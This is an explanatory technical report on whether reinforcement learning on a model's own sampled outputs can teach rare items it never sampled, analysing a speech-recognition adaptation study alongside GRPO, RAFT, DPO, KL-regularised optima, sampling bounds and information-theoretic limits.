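# Can reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs teach it rare items it never sampled?

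## How a model learns from its own outputs, and where the question arose

Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs trains language and speech models without showing them the right answer. The model produces several outputs for the same input, a scoring rule grades each one, and training updates the model's parameters to make the better-scored outputs more probable. Developers mostly apply it after pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. It became prominent through reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers relied mainly on rewards from automatic answer checks. The method grades only what the model produces, so a correct name, fact or solution that the model never produces gets no grade. Researchers disagree about whether the model can learn such an item anyway. A small case from speech recognition shows where the disagreement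 comes from.

### Adapting a recogniser without transcripts

Ling and Ye (2025), in *Customizing Speech Recognition Model with Large Language Model Feedback*, worked with a Microsoft speech recogniser of about 500 million parameters, trained on 60,000 hours of English audio. Such recognisers do well on general speech but worse on the names and terms of a particular trade. The standard remedy is to pay people to transcribe recordings from the new domain, which is slow and expensive, so Ling and Ye wanted to avoid it. They had 300 recorded Starbucks-style food orders, a set of voice-assistant commands, and 300 utterances with dates, addresses and phone numbers that the recogniser was supposed to format readably, as in "(425)-123-4567". They used no transcripts of these recordings in training. Instead, they used a text-only language model as the grader, because it has learned from far more writing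 about coffee than a recogniser has.

Ling and Ye's loop starts with sampling. For any recording, a speech recogniser assigns a probability to every possible transcript. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, treating it as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. They call one output drawn from the policy a sample or rollout. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning began. For each utterance, Ling and Ye generated 24 candidate transcripts and drew 8 of them for training.

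The figure of 24 follows from their search settings. They used a sampling-based form of beam search, which builds several transcripts in parallel, piece by piece, and keeps only the most promising at each step. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* that the common implementations stop once the number of finished candidates equals the beam width, and they added a multiplier, the patience factor, that makes the search run longer. With a width of 8 and a patience of 3, the search stops at 24 finished candidates.

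Scoring comes next. Ling and Ye gave Phi-4-mini, a small language model, the instruction "Generate a message for ordering at Starbucks" and computed how probable each candidate transcript would be as the reply. To this they added the recogniser's own score for the transcript:

r = log P_LLM(transcript | prompt) + λ · log P_ASR(transcript | audio)

The result r is the reward. The weight λ sets how much the sound counts relative to the plausibility of the wording, so that a fluent coffee order that barely resembles the recording does not get too high a reward.

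Then the recogniser's parameters change. The size and direction of the change depend on the advantage, which is how far a sample's reward lies above or below a baseline. Ling and Ye tried three update rules. One was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a mathematics model with 64 samples per question. For n samples of the same input, with rewards r_1 to r_n, GRPO computes the advantage of sample i as

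A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

where mean is the average reward of the group and std its standard deviation. The update raises the probability of samples with a positive advantage and lowers that of samples with a negative one. The full objective also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from the base model.

For example, suppose a correct sample earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and one of eight samples is correct. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct sample has an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. With four correct out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the rewards do not change the model.

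Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RAFT) trains the model to reproduce the best-scored sample for each input and discards the rest. It resembles supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct outputs supplied from outside, except that the outputs are the model's own and nobody has checked them against a transcript. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses a pair of samples, here the best-scored and the worst-scored, and trains the model to favour the better one more strongly than the base model does.

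The choice among these rules often makes only a modest difference. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared them on mathematics problems with four samples per problem. A 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 52.3% with plain RAFT, 56.1% with a refined version of RAFT, and 56.3% with GRPO. In Ling and Ye's set-up, all three rules use transcripts that the recogniser has produced, so an unsampled transcript gets no direct reward under any of them.

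Ling and Ye trained for three epochs, or passes over the recordings. They state that they always sampled with the latest parameters, which makes the training on-policy. Off-policy training uses outputs from another source, such as an older copy of the model or a human writer. However, Ling and Ye describe the sampling step as using the pretrained recogniser, so it is not certain which version produced the samples. This matters for uncommon names because a recogniser that improves during training may begin to produce a name that its earlier version missed.

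### The small gain on food orders

Ling and Ye measured word error rate and entity word error rate. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Entity word error rate counts only errors on named entities and domain terms, and the table gives it in per cent. Their baseline, self-training, trains the recogniser on whichever of its own transcripts it scores highest, with no outside grader.

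| Training | Food ordering | Voice commands | Number formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17.79 | 17.02 | 52.14 |
| Self-training | 14.42 | 12.74 | 39.29 |
| RAFT | 13.80 | 6.31 | 32.14 |
| DPO | 14.16 | 7.14 | 32.14 |
| GRPO | 14.16 | 8.21 | 32.14 |

With RAFT, entity errors fell by 63% on voice commands, 38% on number formatting and 22% on food orders. (Ling and Ye put the average improvement over the base model at 50%, but the averages in their table, 28.98 and 17.42, give 40%.) Voice commands and food orders started from almost the same error rate, so less room for improvement cannot explain the smaller gain on food orders. The language model's feedback halved the errors that self-training had left on voice commands, but removed only 4% of those it had left on food orders.

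Ling and Ye believe the reason is that the food domain contains rare entities that the recogniser "never sampled during RL training", which kept it from learning the correct transcriptions. They did not test this. A direct test would be to list the menu items, search for each one in the saved samples, and compare the error rates on the names that were found with those on the names that were not.

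Another of their own experiments gives some reason to doubt that missing samples were the main obstacle. On the same food orders, they tried two ways of using Phi-4-mini after recognition, without training the recogniser. In re-ranking, the language model picks the best transcript from the recogniser's candidates. This gave an entity word error rate of 13.80, the same as RAFT, as one would expect if the candidate list limits both methods. In rewriting, the language model corrects the transcript freely and can put in a name that appears in no candidate. If missing samples were the main obstacle, rewriting should have done clearly better, but it lowered the rate only to 13.50.

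The comparison does not refute Ling and Ye, though. The rewriting model receives only text, and once the recogniser has turned a drink's name into an unrelated phrase, the text may not contain enough to recover it. Phi-4-mini may also not have learned the names. The food test had only about 500 utterances and no reported error bars, so a difference of 0.3 points may be very weak evidence either way.

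The reward could be at fault, because a name that is uncommon in text lowers the log-probability of any transcript that contains it. A mishearing made of everyday words can therefore outscore the correct transcript even when the correct one is among the eight samples. Mentioning Starbucks in the prompt should partly counteract this, and it does seem to help. When Ling and Ye shortened the instruction to "Generate a message", RAFT's entity word error rate on food orders rose from 13.80 to 14.42, the same rate as self-training. RAFT has a further problem because it always keeps the best-scored of the eight samples, so if none of them has the name right, the recogniser trains on a wrong transcript.

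Human transcripts remove the doubt about the reward, and an Amazon team that used them found a related pattern. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers with GRPO under different rewards. One reward fell as the sample's word error rate rose. Another was 1 for a perfect transcript and 0 for anything else. On People's Speech, a difficult collection, the graded reward reduced their smaller recogniser's word error rate from 23.5% to 21.53%, while the all-or-nothing reward reduced it to 22.29%. On collections with low error rates, the two did about equally well. Shivakumar and colleagues think the all-or-nothing reward did worse on difficult audio because the recogniser was less likely to generate a perfect transcript there. This too is a conjecture, and it concerns whole utterances, but the contrast between hard and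 easy collections gives it some support. The team also found no significant difference between 6 and 10 samples per utterance, though that is a narrow range to test.

### What "never sampled" can mean

Ling and Ye's phrase could mean that the recogniser gives a name a probability of exactly zero, that it gives the name a low probability, that the name did not appear in a certain number of draws, or that the recogniser has no information about the name. People easily confuse these meanings, but the evidence for each is quite different.

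Models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero. Language models and most recognisers write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they turn raw scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that the softmax gives every token a positive probability as long as the scores are finite, so every finite output that the generation rules permit also has a positive probability. Ling and Ye's recogniser uses 6,000 word pieces. Such sets normally include the single letters, so the recogniser can in principle spell any drink on the menu. Exact zeros come from the way one draws samples. Some methods exclude the least probable tokens at each step. Beam search drops low-scoring beginnings, so a name whose first piece scores badly can be dropped even if the rest of it would have scored well.

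In this report, a rare item is a word, name, fact or solution to which the model gives a low probability where it would be correct. Rarity is relative to the model, so a drink that thousands of people order every day is a rare item for a recogniser that had few examples of it in training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper on what pre-training contributes to later training, uses "coverage" to mean the probability a model gives to good responses. When coverage is low, a good response takes many draws to appear. With independent draws, an item of probability p takes 1/p draws on average, or 100 draws at 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%.

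An unsampled item is one that did not appear in a stated number of draws, whatever its true probability. Of the four meanings, this is the only one that an experimenter can observe directly. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. Drawing exactly k samples per question gives a noisy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

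1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no correct one. Pass@k is the average of the whole expression over all problems. A problem with one correct program among 200 samples contributes 0.005 to pass@1 and 0.5 to pass@100.

Whether an item appears in a model's outputs can depend on how many samples are drawn. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, so it could write many correct programs that a single attempt usually missed. Greedy decoding, which produces one output by taking the most probable token at every step, doesn't show these less probable outputs. Sampling also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution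 before each draw, so an item may be unsampled at one temperature and appear at another. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single sample and 0.8 was best for a hundred.

### How much zero hits can prove

If an item has probability p and the draws are independent, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still compatible with zero hits at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

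(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004) give this formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small clinical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and they warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n.

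Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, sampled 128 answers to each of many factual questions before training their models, and grouped together the questions that received no correct answers. For 128 draws, the bound on the success probability is 2.3%, so a question that a model would answer correctly once in fifty attempts can end up in this group. Questions with low enough success probabilities usually will. Codex has a success probability of 0.005 per sample on one of Chen and colleagues' example programming problems, and would fail in all of 128 independent draws 53% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore do not treat zero hits as proof that a fact is missing from the model.

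When no sample is correct, doubling the number of samples only halves the upper bound on the probability of a correct answer. Wu and colleagues, who drew up to 8,192 samples per question on some tests, calculate that even if none of them is correct, the probability could still be as high as about 0.037%. That is very low for someone who wants a correct answer on the first attempt. It matters more in a training run that draws millions of samples, although each question gets only a small share of them.

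For the food orders the bound is very loose. Eight independent draws without a hit are compatible with a true probability of up to 31%, and 24 draws (eight in each of three epochs) with up to 12%. Ling and Ye's draws were not independent, because they came from a beam search. A beam search looks for probable transcripts and would be unlikely to miss one with a probability of 31%, so the real ceiling must be lower, though no simple formula gives it. But Ling and Ye discarded two thirds of what the search found, so a name could be "never sampled" even if the search had found it in all three epochs. Suppose that exactly one of the 24 candidates in each epoch has the name right, and that the 8 they keep are a random choice. The correct transcript then has a one-in-three chance of being kept each time, and in about 30% of such cases it never reaches training.

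These calculations cannot show whether the model holds any information about an item. An item is latent if the model has stored it or can assemble it but seldom or never outputs it, and absent if the model holds no usable information about it. Both kinds can give zero hits in any practical number of samples, so evidence that they differ has to come from somewhere else. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for it in the models' internal states. They trained a simple classifier to judge from those states whether an answer was correct. For 9% of their questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

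The distinction between latent and absent items is less sharp for speech than for facts, because the recording contains the sound of the name. If a drink's name appeared a few times in a recogniser's 60,000 hours of training audio, but the recogniser now prefers a more common phrase that sounds similar, the name is latent. A recogniser may still correctly spell a name that never appeared in its training audio if the spelling is regular. The sound is much less helpful when a new name isn't spelled the way it sounds, as with many brand names and foreign words.

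## The case that an item never sampled cannot be learned

When Ling and Ye blamed missing samples for the small gain on food orders, they assumed that a recogniser cannot learn a name it never samples. The argument for this has three premises: a training update is a sum over the outputs the model sampled, an item it did not sample adds no term to that sum, and updates on other outputs do not raise the item's probability. If all three are true, no amount of training on the same samples will teach the model the name.

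Under the training formulas, an unsampled item adds nothing to the update, but updates on other outputs could still raise its probability. Whether they do depends on how the model turns its parameters into probabilities, and most of the dispute is about that.

### An update contains only sampled outputs

Most of the algorithms in question descend from REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For one input with samples y_1 to y_N, REINFORCE changes the parameters θ by

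Δθ = η · (1/N) · Σ_j A_j · ∇ log p(y_j)

The gradient ∇ log p(y_j) is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the log-probability of sample y_j fastest. The advantage A_j sets the sign and weight of each term, and η is the step size. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) gives GRPO's gradient in the same form, leaving out the limit on step size and the KL penalty, which penalises drift from the base model. The RAFT and DPO updates also contain terms only for outputs in the training batch, so a correct name outside the batch would not change the update even if it had the highest reward.

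With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO gets no learning signal from a group without a correct sample, because all the rewards in the group are equal. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0 would leave the advantage undefined, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor, which makes the advantage 0. *LatentRevise* (2026), which proposes a way to train on such failures, calls an input "zero-hit" if none of its samples passes the check.

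*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined the training update when all of a problem's rewards are equal. The experiment used 190 mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update, so training on these problems mostly kept the model from changing.

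If each sample is independently correct with probability p, a group of N samples contains no correct one with probability (1 − p)^N. The table gives this probability for one of Ling and Ye's groups of 8, for three epochs of such groups, and for a group of 64, the size GRPO's developers used.

| Probability of the item | 8 draws | 24 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 79% | 53% |
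| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

With 24 draws, a name with a one-in-ten chance will probably turn up, but a name with a one-in-a-hundred chance probably won't. *ANCORA* (2026) makes the same calculation for tasks such as writing well-formed proofs. With 8 samples and a 1/256 chance of a valid output, about 97% of groups give no gradient. These figures assume that draws are independent, which is not true of beam search, and that the probability stays fixed, though training on other inputs may change it.

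Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a base model on a task far too hard for it, with a right-or-wrong reward. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because every attempt failed. Verma concludes that "RL amplifies successes. It cannot manufacture them." The same set-up did begin to learn once Verma started it on an easier task. This is a single run, and 156 steps without a success don't show whether the model could never do the task or would do it once in a million attempts.

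Two of Verma's other runs show how easy it is to misread a zero reward. In one, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics had zero reward and zero loss on about 70% of its steps. Verma was ready to stop the run, but on the steps where some attempts succeeded, the average reward was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily from them. In the other, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer before it was complete. After Verma raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the reward climbed to 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3, so the earlier limit had hidden the model's ability to learn the puzzle.

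### What updates on other outputs do

Suppose that a recogniser chooses among a fixed list of complete transcripts and keeps a separate score θ_i for each one. The softmax then gives transcript i the probability

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_k exp(θ_k)

If transcript k earns reward r_k, the average reward is r̄ = Σ_k p_k r_k. Raising θ_i by a small amount changes p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and every other p_k at the rate −p_k p_i. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

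∂r̄/∂θ_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ_k p_k r_k = p_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the expected push on item i, the average over all the samples that the model might draw. If a correct item earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, its expected push is always positive, but it is tiny when the item is rare. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.25, and at 0.001 it is about 0.001, which is 250 times weaker. When training subtracts no baseline, the rare item's push comes entirely from the roughly one draw in 1,000 that produces it, and the other draws change nothing.

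Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result for models that write token by token. For a given input, let V be the expected reward and σ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's outputs. Then

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens and γ measures how strongly the model's raw scores respond to changes in the parameters. If nearly all outputs earn the same reward, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient, however bad that reward is. For a right-or-wrong reward σ equals √(p(1 − p)), so it shrinks as the correct output becomes rarer.

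Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many inputs had a low average reward that barely varied, and the models improved little on those inputs during reinforcement learning. Learning was still extremely slow in controlled experiments designed to rule out insufficient exploration as the cause, so even a model that explores enough may learn a rare item very slowly. A higher learning rate or temperature did not solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised fine-tuning worked much better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on correct outputs for 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all the inputs.

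GRPO partly makes up for the weak push because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One correct sample among N − 1 wrong ones gets an advantage of √(N − 1), which rises from 2.6 in a group of 8 to 7.9 in a group of 64. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success strongly, but only if the group contains one.

What happens to the correct item when the model draws something else? If the model samples item j with advantage A, the score of j changes by ηA(1 − p_j) and the score of every other item i changes by −ηA p_i. For small steps, the change in log p_i is the change in the item's own score minus the average change in all scores, weighted by probability. That average is ηA(p_j − Σ_k p_k²), so for an unsampled item

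Δ log p_i = −ηA (p_i + p_j − Σ_k p_k²)

Suppose a recogniser gives three wrong transcripts probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.049, and the correct one 0.001. The sum of the squared probabilities is about 0.815. If the recogniser samples the most likely transcript and training penalises it with A = −1, the log-probability of the correct transcript changes by +0.086η. If it instead samples the wrong transcript with probability 0.05, the same penalty changes the log-probability of the correct transcript by −0.764η. The correct transcript becomes less likely in the second case because the scores of unsampled transcripts rise in proportion to their probabilities. The score of the most likely transcript rises by 0.90η and that of the correct one by only 0.001η, so nearly all the probability freed by the penalty goes to the most likely transcript.

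If every wrong draw carried the same penalty, these effects would almost cancel. The recogniser draws the favourite much more often than the alternatives, and the correct transcript gains about 0.002η per draw on average. Under GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, even this gain disappears, because every advantage in a group of wrong samples is zero. But Ling and Ye's reward is a sum of log-probabilities, so eight wrong transcripts will nearly always get eight different rewards, and training will push the recogniser from one wrong transcript towards another.

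This could help a little. If training penalised the favourite until its probability was close to zero, the correct transcript's share could rise from 0.1% to at most 1%, because the two other wrong transcripts would gain at least in proportion. At 1%, it would still be the least probable of the three remaining transcripts, but the chance of drawing it at least once in 24 attempts would be about 21%, up from about 2%. In this model, however, training cannot single out the correct transcript. Any unsampled wrong transcript that also started at 0.1% would gain exactly as much, because the formula for an unsampled item contains its probability and not its reward.

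*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) similarly analyzes single tokens and concludes that rewards and penalties both tend to concentrate probability on the top-ranked candidate. It calls the flow of freed probability to already probable tokens the "squeeze effect", a term from Ren and Sutherland. Consistent with this, the measured gap between the top-ranked token and the lower-ranked ones widened during training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a scenario in which training reinforces probable but suboptimal actions and overlooks a better one that starts with a low probability, though it adds that longer training may eventually reach it.

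*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) gives some evidence from reasoning problems. On the problems where training made a model less accurate, the correct solutions had a low likelihood before training, and training tended to lower it further. The low starting likelihood fits the squeeze effect and is more informative than the drop, since choosing problems on which accuracy fell more or less guarantees that correct solutions became less probable.

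The arithmetic above assumes that each transcript has its own separate score. A real recogniser computes every score from the same parameters, so an update that raises the score of one name may also raise the score of another that sounds similar or shares some of its word pieces. Separate scores rule out this effect, so the arithmetic assumes the premise in dispute. It shows that the softmax alone is not enough for the model to learn an unsampled item, but it cannot show that the model has no other way to learn it.

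### An early test in machine translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the pessimistic view. They first simulated the last layer of a translation system, with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and a separate score for each. They took the starting scores from a trained system at 1,000 points in real text. One target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that started out most probable earned 1, and all others earned nothing.

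In a simulation by Choshen and colleagues, REINFORCE made the target token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if that token had started in second place. When it had started below fourth place, they saw hardly any rise in its probability even after a million steps, roughly their estimate of the length of a real training run. They had also set the learning rate about a thousand times higher than usual, because lower rates produced no improvement.

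The reward scheme made the target hard to learn. The early favourites earned some reward every time the model drew them, and without a baseline each of those draws raised their probability. GRPO would penalise a favourite in any group made up of favourites and the target. But Choshen and colleagues also tried a method that compares 20 samples with one another, and the result was much the same. It moved targets from second place to first but had difficulty with those that started third or lower. So the lack of a comparison between samples can't fully explain the result.

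They then trained a real German–English system. When its first choice was not the target, the target was outside its top three about half the time, and the simulation suggests that such targets would gain little. Training raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 30.31 to 30.73. When the researchers repeated the training with a constant reward of 1 for every output, the score reached 30.72. A constant reward contains no information about translation, so they suspect that much of the gain came from the model becoming more confident in tokens it already preferred.

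GRPO would not reproduce the gain from a constant reward, since equal rewards give it no gradient. Still, Ling and Ye found a similar effect with food orders. Self-training with no outside grader achieved 84% of RAFT's reduction in entity errors, so most of RAFT's improvement may have had little to do with the language model's feedback.

The simulation is limited because its separate scores rule out any help from related words. The real system shared its parameters, and after training it, the researchers found more targets ranked first, fewer ranked second, and little consistent change in the rest of the top ten. Other machine-translation researchers have since disputed how far these results extend.

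### When the probability is exactly zero

The correct item in these examples always has a positive probability, but common sampling settings can reduce it to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both discard the other tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) introduced a training method with a top-p mask, whose formula gives every token outside the set a probability of exactly 0.

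If the four probabilities in the earlier example belonged to single tokens, top-p sampling would keep two wrong tokens at 0.95 and three at 0.99. In both cases the correct token would have zero probability of being drawn, and more draws would not help, since the chance of missing it in N draws, (1 − 0)^N, is 1 for any N. A name made of several word pieces is easier to block, because excluding one piece at one step blocks the whole name. Beam search can block a name in the same way, and Choshen and colleagues note that it explores less than drawing token by token. A developer can remove these zeros by changing a setting, because they come from the sampling procedure.

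The KL penalty produces a different kind of barrier. With this penalty, training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the base model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the proof that exactly one distribution maximises this:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the base model and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward multiplies the probability that the base model already gives an output, so an output with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Giving such an output any positive probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

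This formula implies that reinforcement learning can make a rare item common, although people sometimes take it as proof that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model. If the correct transcript has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β = 0.1, then the reward multiplies the correct transcript's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, and its probability at the optimum is 96%. Only a probability of exactly zero cannot be raised this way. Dymetman assumes that the base model has no exact zeros, and models with a softmax rarely do. Wu and colleagues also allow that training can raise a solution from a negligible probability to an observable one without changing which outputs are possible in principle.

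The formula describes where training would end up with unlimited sampling and a model flexible enough to represent the optimum, but not how long that would take. As β gets smaller, the ideal policy approaches the base model restricted to correct outputs, which keep their relative probabilities. Dymetman expects that real models under the same pressure will tend to concentrate on a few correct outputs instead. A rare correct wording may then disappear because a common one earns the same reward.

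### How much information a reward carries

A last argument for the pessimistic view counts bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the average information in one right-or-wrong result, for a success probability p, as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a binary reward with success probability p peaks at one bit when p = 0.5. It is about 0.54 bits at one success in eight, about 0.011 bits at one in a thousand, and zero if success is impossible.

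*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the training update cannot get around this limit. The update is the advantage multiplied by ∇ log p of the sampled output. That gradient can be computed without the rewards, so any information the update contains about them must come from the advantage. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂ B bits. If the starting policy never earns a reward, the advantage never varies, and the model "won't learn anything". Thinking Machines adds that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE and GRPO.

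Ling and Ye's recogniser has 6,000 word pieces, so a name of five arbitrary pieces is one of 6,000⁵ possibilities, or about 7.8 × 10¹⁸. Identifying it takes log₂(6,000⁵), or about 63 bits, which means at least 63 yes-or-no questions even if each one halves the remaining possibilities. Sampling is far less efficient, because each sample is a guess at the complete name and a wrong guess rules out only one possibility.

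But the figure of 63 bits applies to a name about which the recogniser has no information. If the recogniser already gives the name a probability of 0.001, it needs only about 10 more bits (log₂ 1,000), and a single success supplies them. The average information per sample is low only because successes are rare. Counting bits therefore gives a strong argument against learning absent items by trial and error, but a much weaker one against learning latent items. Ling and Ye's graded reward can also carry more than one bit because it takes many values, although those bits concern only transcripts the recogniser has produced.

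The limit looks even more severe for long tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that an AI agent may write more than a million tokens before it is told whether it succeeded, so it receives less than one bit of information per million tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) objects that, by such counts, supervised training on a model's own successful outputs should easily beat reinforcement learning because it has a training signal at every token, yet in practice it does worse.

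The objection is a good reason not to use bits per token to predict how fast a model will improve, but it does not show that the model can learn an item it never produces. The only outside information that a model's own successful outputs contain about what is correct is that they passed the check. If no output has passed, neither method has a correct example to train the model on.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved formal versions of this intuition for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and each input has exactly one correct response. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of α, the number of reward checks needed grows roughly as 1/α. For responses on which the base model does no better than uniform guessing, the number can grow as k^N, where k is the size of the vocabulary and N is the length of the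 response. They also proved that in the worst case, no other algorithm that receives a reward only for complete responses can do much better. This is a worst case for a simple model, so a real network may do better when its inputs have more in common.

If the reward comes after every token, the worst-case number of checks grows as N × k, where N is the vocabulary size and k is the number of tokens. For five tokens from a vocabulary of 6,000, that means 30,000 checks instead of 7.8 × 10¹⁸. In an experiment on an artificial task, responses that started with a probability near zero stayed there when the reward covered only the complete response, but improved when it covered each token.

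A recogniser rarely has to guess uniformly, because it has the audio of the name. Suppose a name has five pieces, and the recogniser gives each correct piece a probability of 0.25 when the earlier pieces are right. The whole name then has a probability of about 0.001 and takes about 1,000 draws to appear, although each piece is easy to sample. With a check after each piece, about 20 draws would be enough. But checking each piece requires the correct transcript, and Ling and Ye were trying to do without transcripts.

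## The case that rare items turn up and are then reinforced

A softmax without truncation gives every item some probability, so a model that draws enough samples will eventually produce even a rare one. A name with a probability of 0.001 probably won't appear in 24 transcripts, but it probably will in a few thousand. If the item then earns a good reward, the update makes it slightly more likely, and it appears again sooner. Yang and colleagues, for instance, found that facts missing from 128 samples appeared during training.

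This argument does not depend on related items, so it would hold even if every transcript had its own separate score. Its weakness is that a process that works in principle may need far more draws than anyone has time to run.

### How long a rare item takes to become common

Suppose a recogniser chooses from a fixed list of transcripts, and only the correct one earns a reward. The recogniser draws it with probability p. Each time it does, the softmax update with step size η raises log p by about cη, where c is 1 plus the sum of all the squared probabilities and so lies between 1 and 2. A fixed rise in log p means a rise in p that is proportional to p itself. Rarity therefore slows learning twice over: the recogniser seldom draws the transcript, and it gains little when it does. Multiplying the two effects gives, for small p,

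dp/dt ≈ c · p²

where t is the number of draws times η. If c stays roughly constant, the solution is

1/p(0) − 1/p(t) = c · t

so the transcript takes off after a time of about 1/(c · p(0)). A transcript that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. For most of that time there is little to see. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about nine tenths of the wait, and the rest of the climb is quick. If the steps are so large that one success makes the transcript common, nearly all the time goes on waiting for the first draw. That wait is 1/p draws on average, so the tenfold rule still holds.

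*The RL Perceptron* (2023), a theoretical study of a simplified learner, describes a similar curve. When the learner earned a reward only if it got every decision in a series right, its average reward stayed flat and then jumped. The flat period was longer for longer series, and a penalty for failure shortened it.

Supervised fine-tuning is much faster because every update uses the correct transcript. This removes one factor of p, so the time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. In this simple model, raising p from 0.1% to 50% takes more than a hundred times as many reinforcement learning draws as supervised updates of the same size.

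The wait can be far longer for long chains of decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem in which the score of the best action at an early step keeps falling until the model has learned a step further along the chain, and by then the action is extremely unlikely. An item may therefore always have a positive probability and still not become common in any training run of realistic length.

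### What GRPO and clipping change

GRPO raises the probability of a rare correct transcript faster than REINFORCE with no baseline. When one sample in a group of 8 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65 and each failure an advantage of −0.38. The penalties on the failures have almost no net effect on the correct transcript's probability, as explained earlier, so at the same learning rate that probability rises about 2.65 times as fast as under REINFORCE. With one success in a group of 64, the factor is about 7.9.

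The p² law still applies as long as a group rarely contains more than one success. At a success probability of 0.001, only about 1 in 125 groups of 8 samples contains any successes.

Clipping can slow the climb again. For a sample with advantage A, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model drew it. GRPO then maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

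where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. As He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, explain, a correct sample stops contributing once its probability has risen by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, one batch can raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.6, but a probability of 0.001 only to about 0.0012.

At that rate, a transcript needs 26 rewarded batches to get from 0.1% to 10%. Most groups of 8 would contain no success, so the recogniser would have to draw about 750 of them, or 6,000 transcripts of the same recording, whereas Ling and Ye drew 24.

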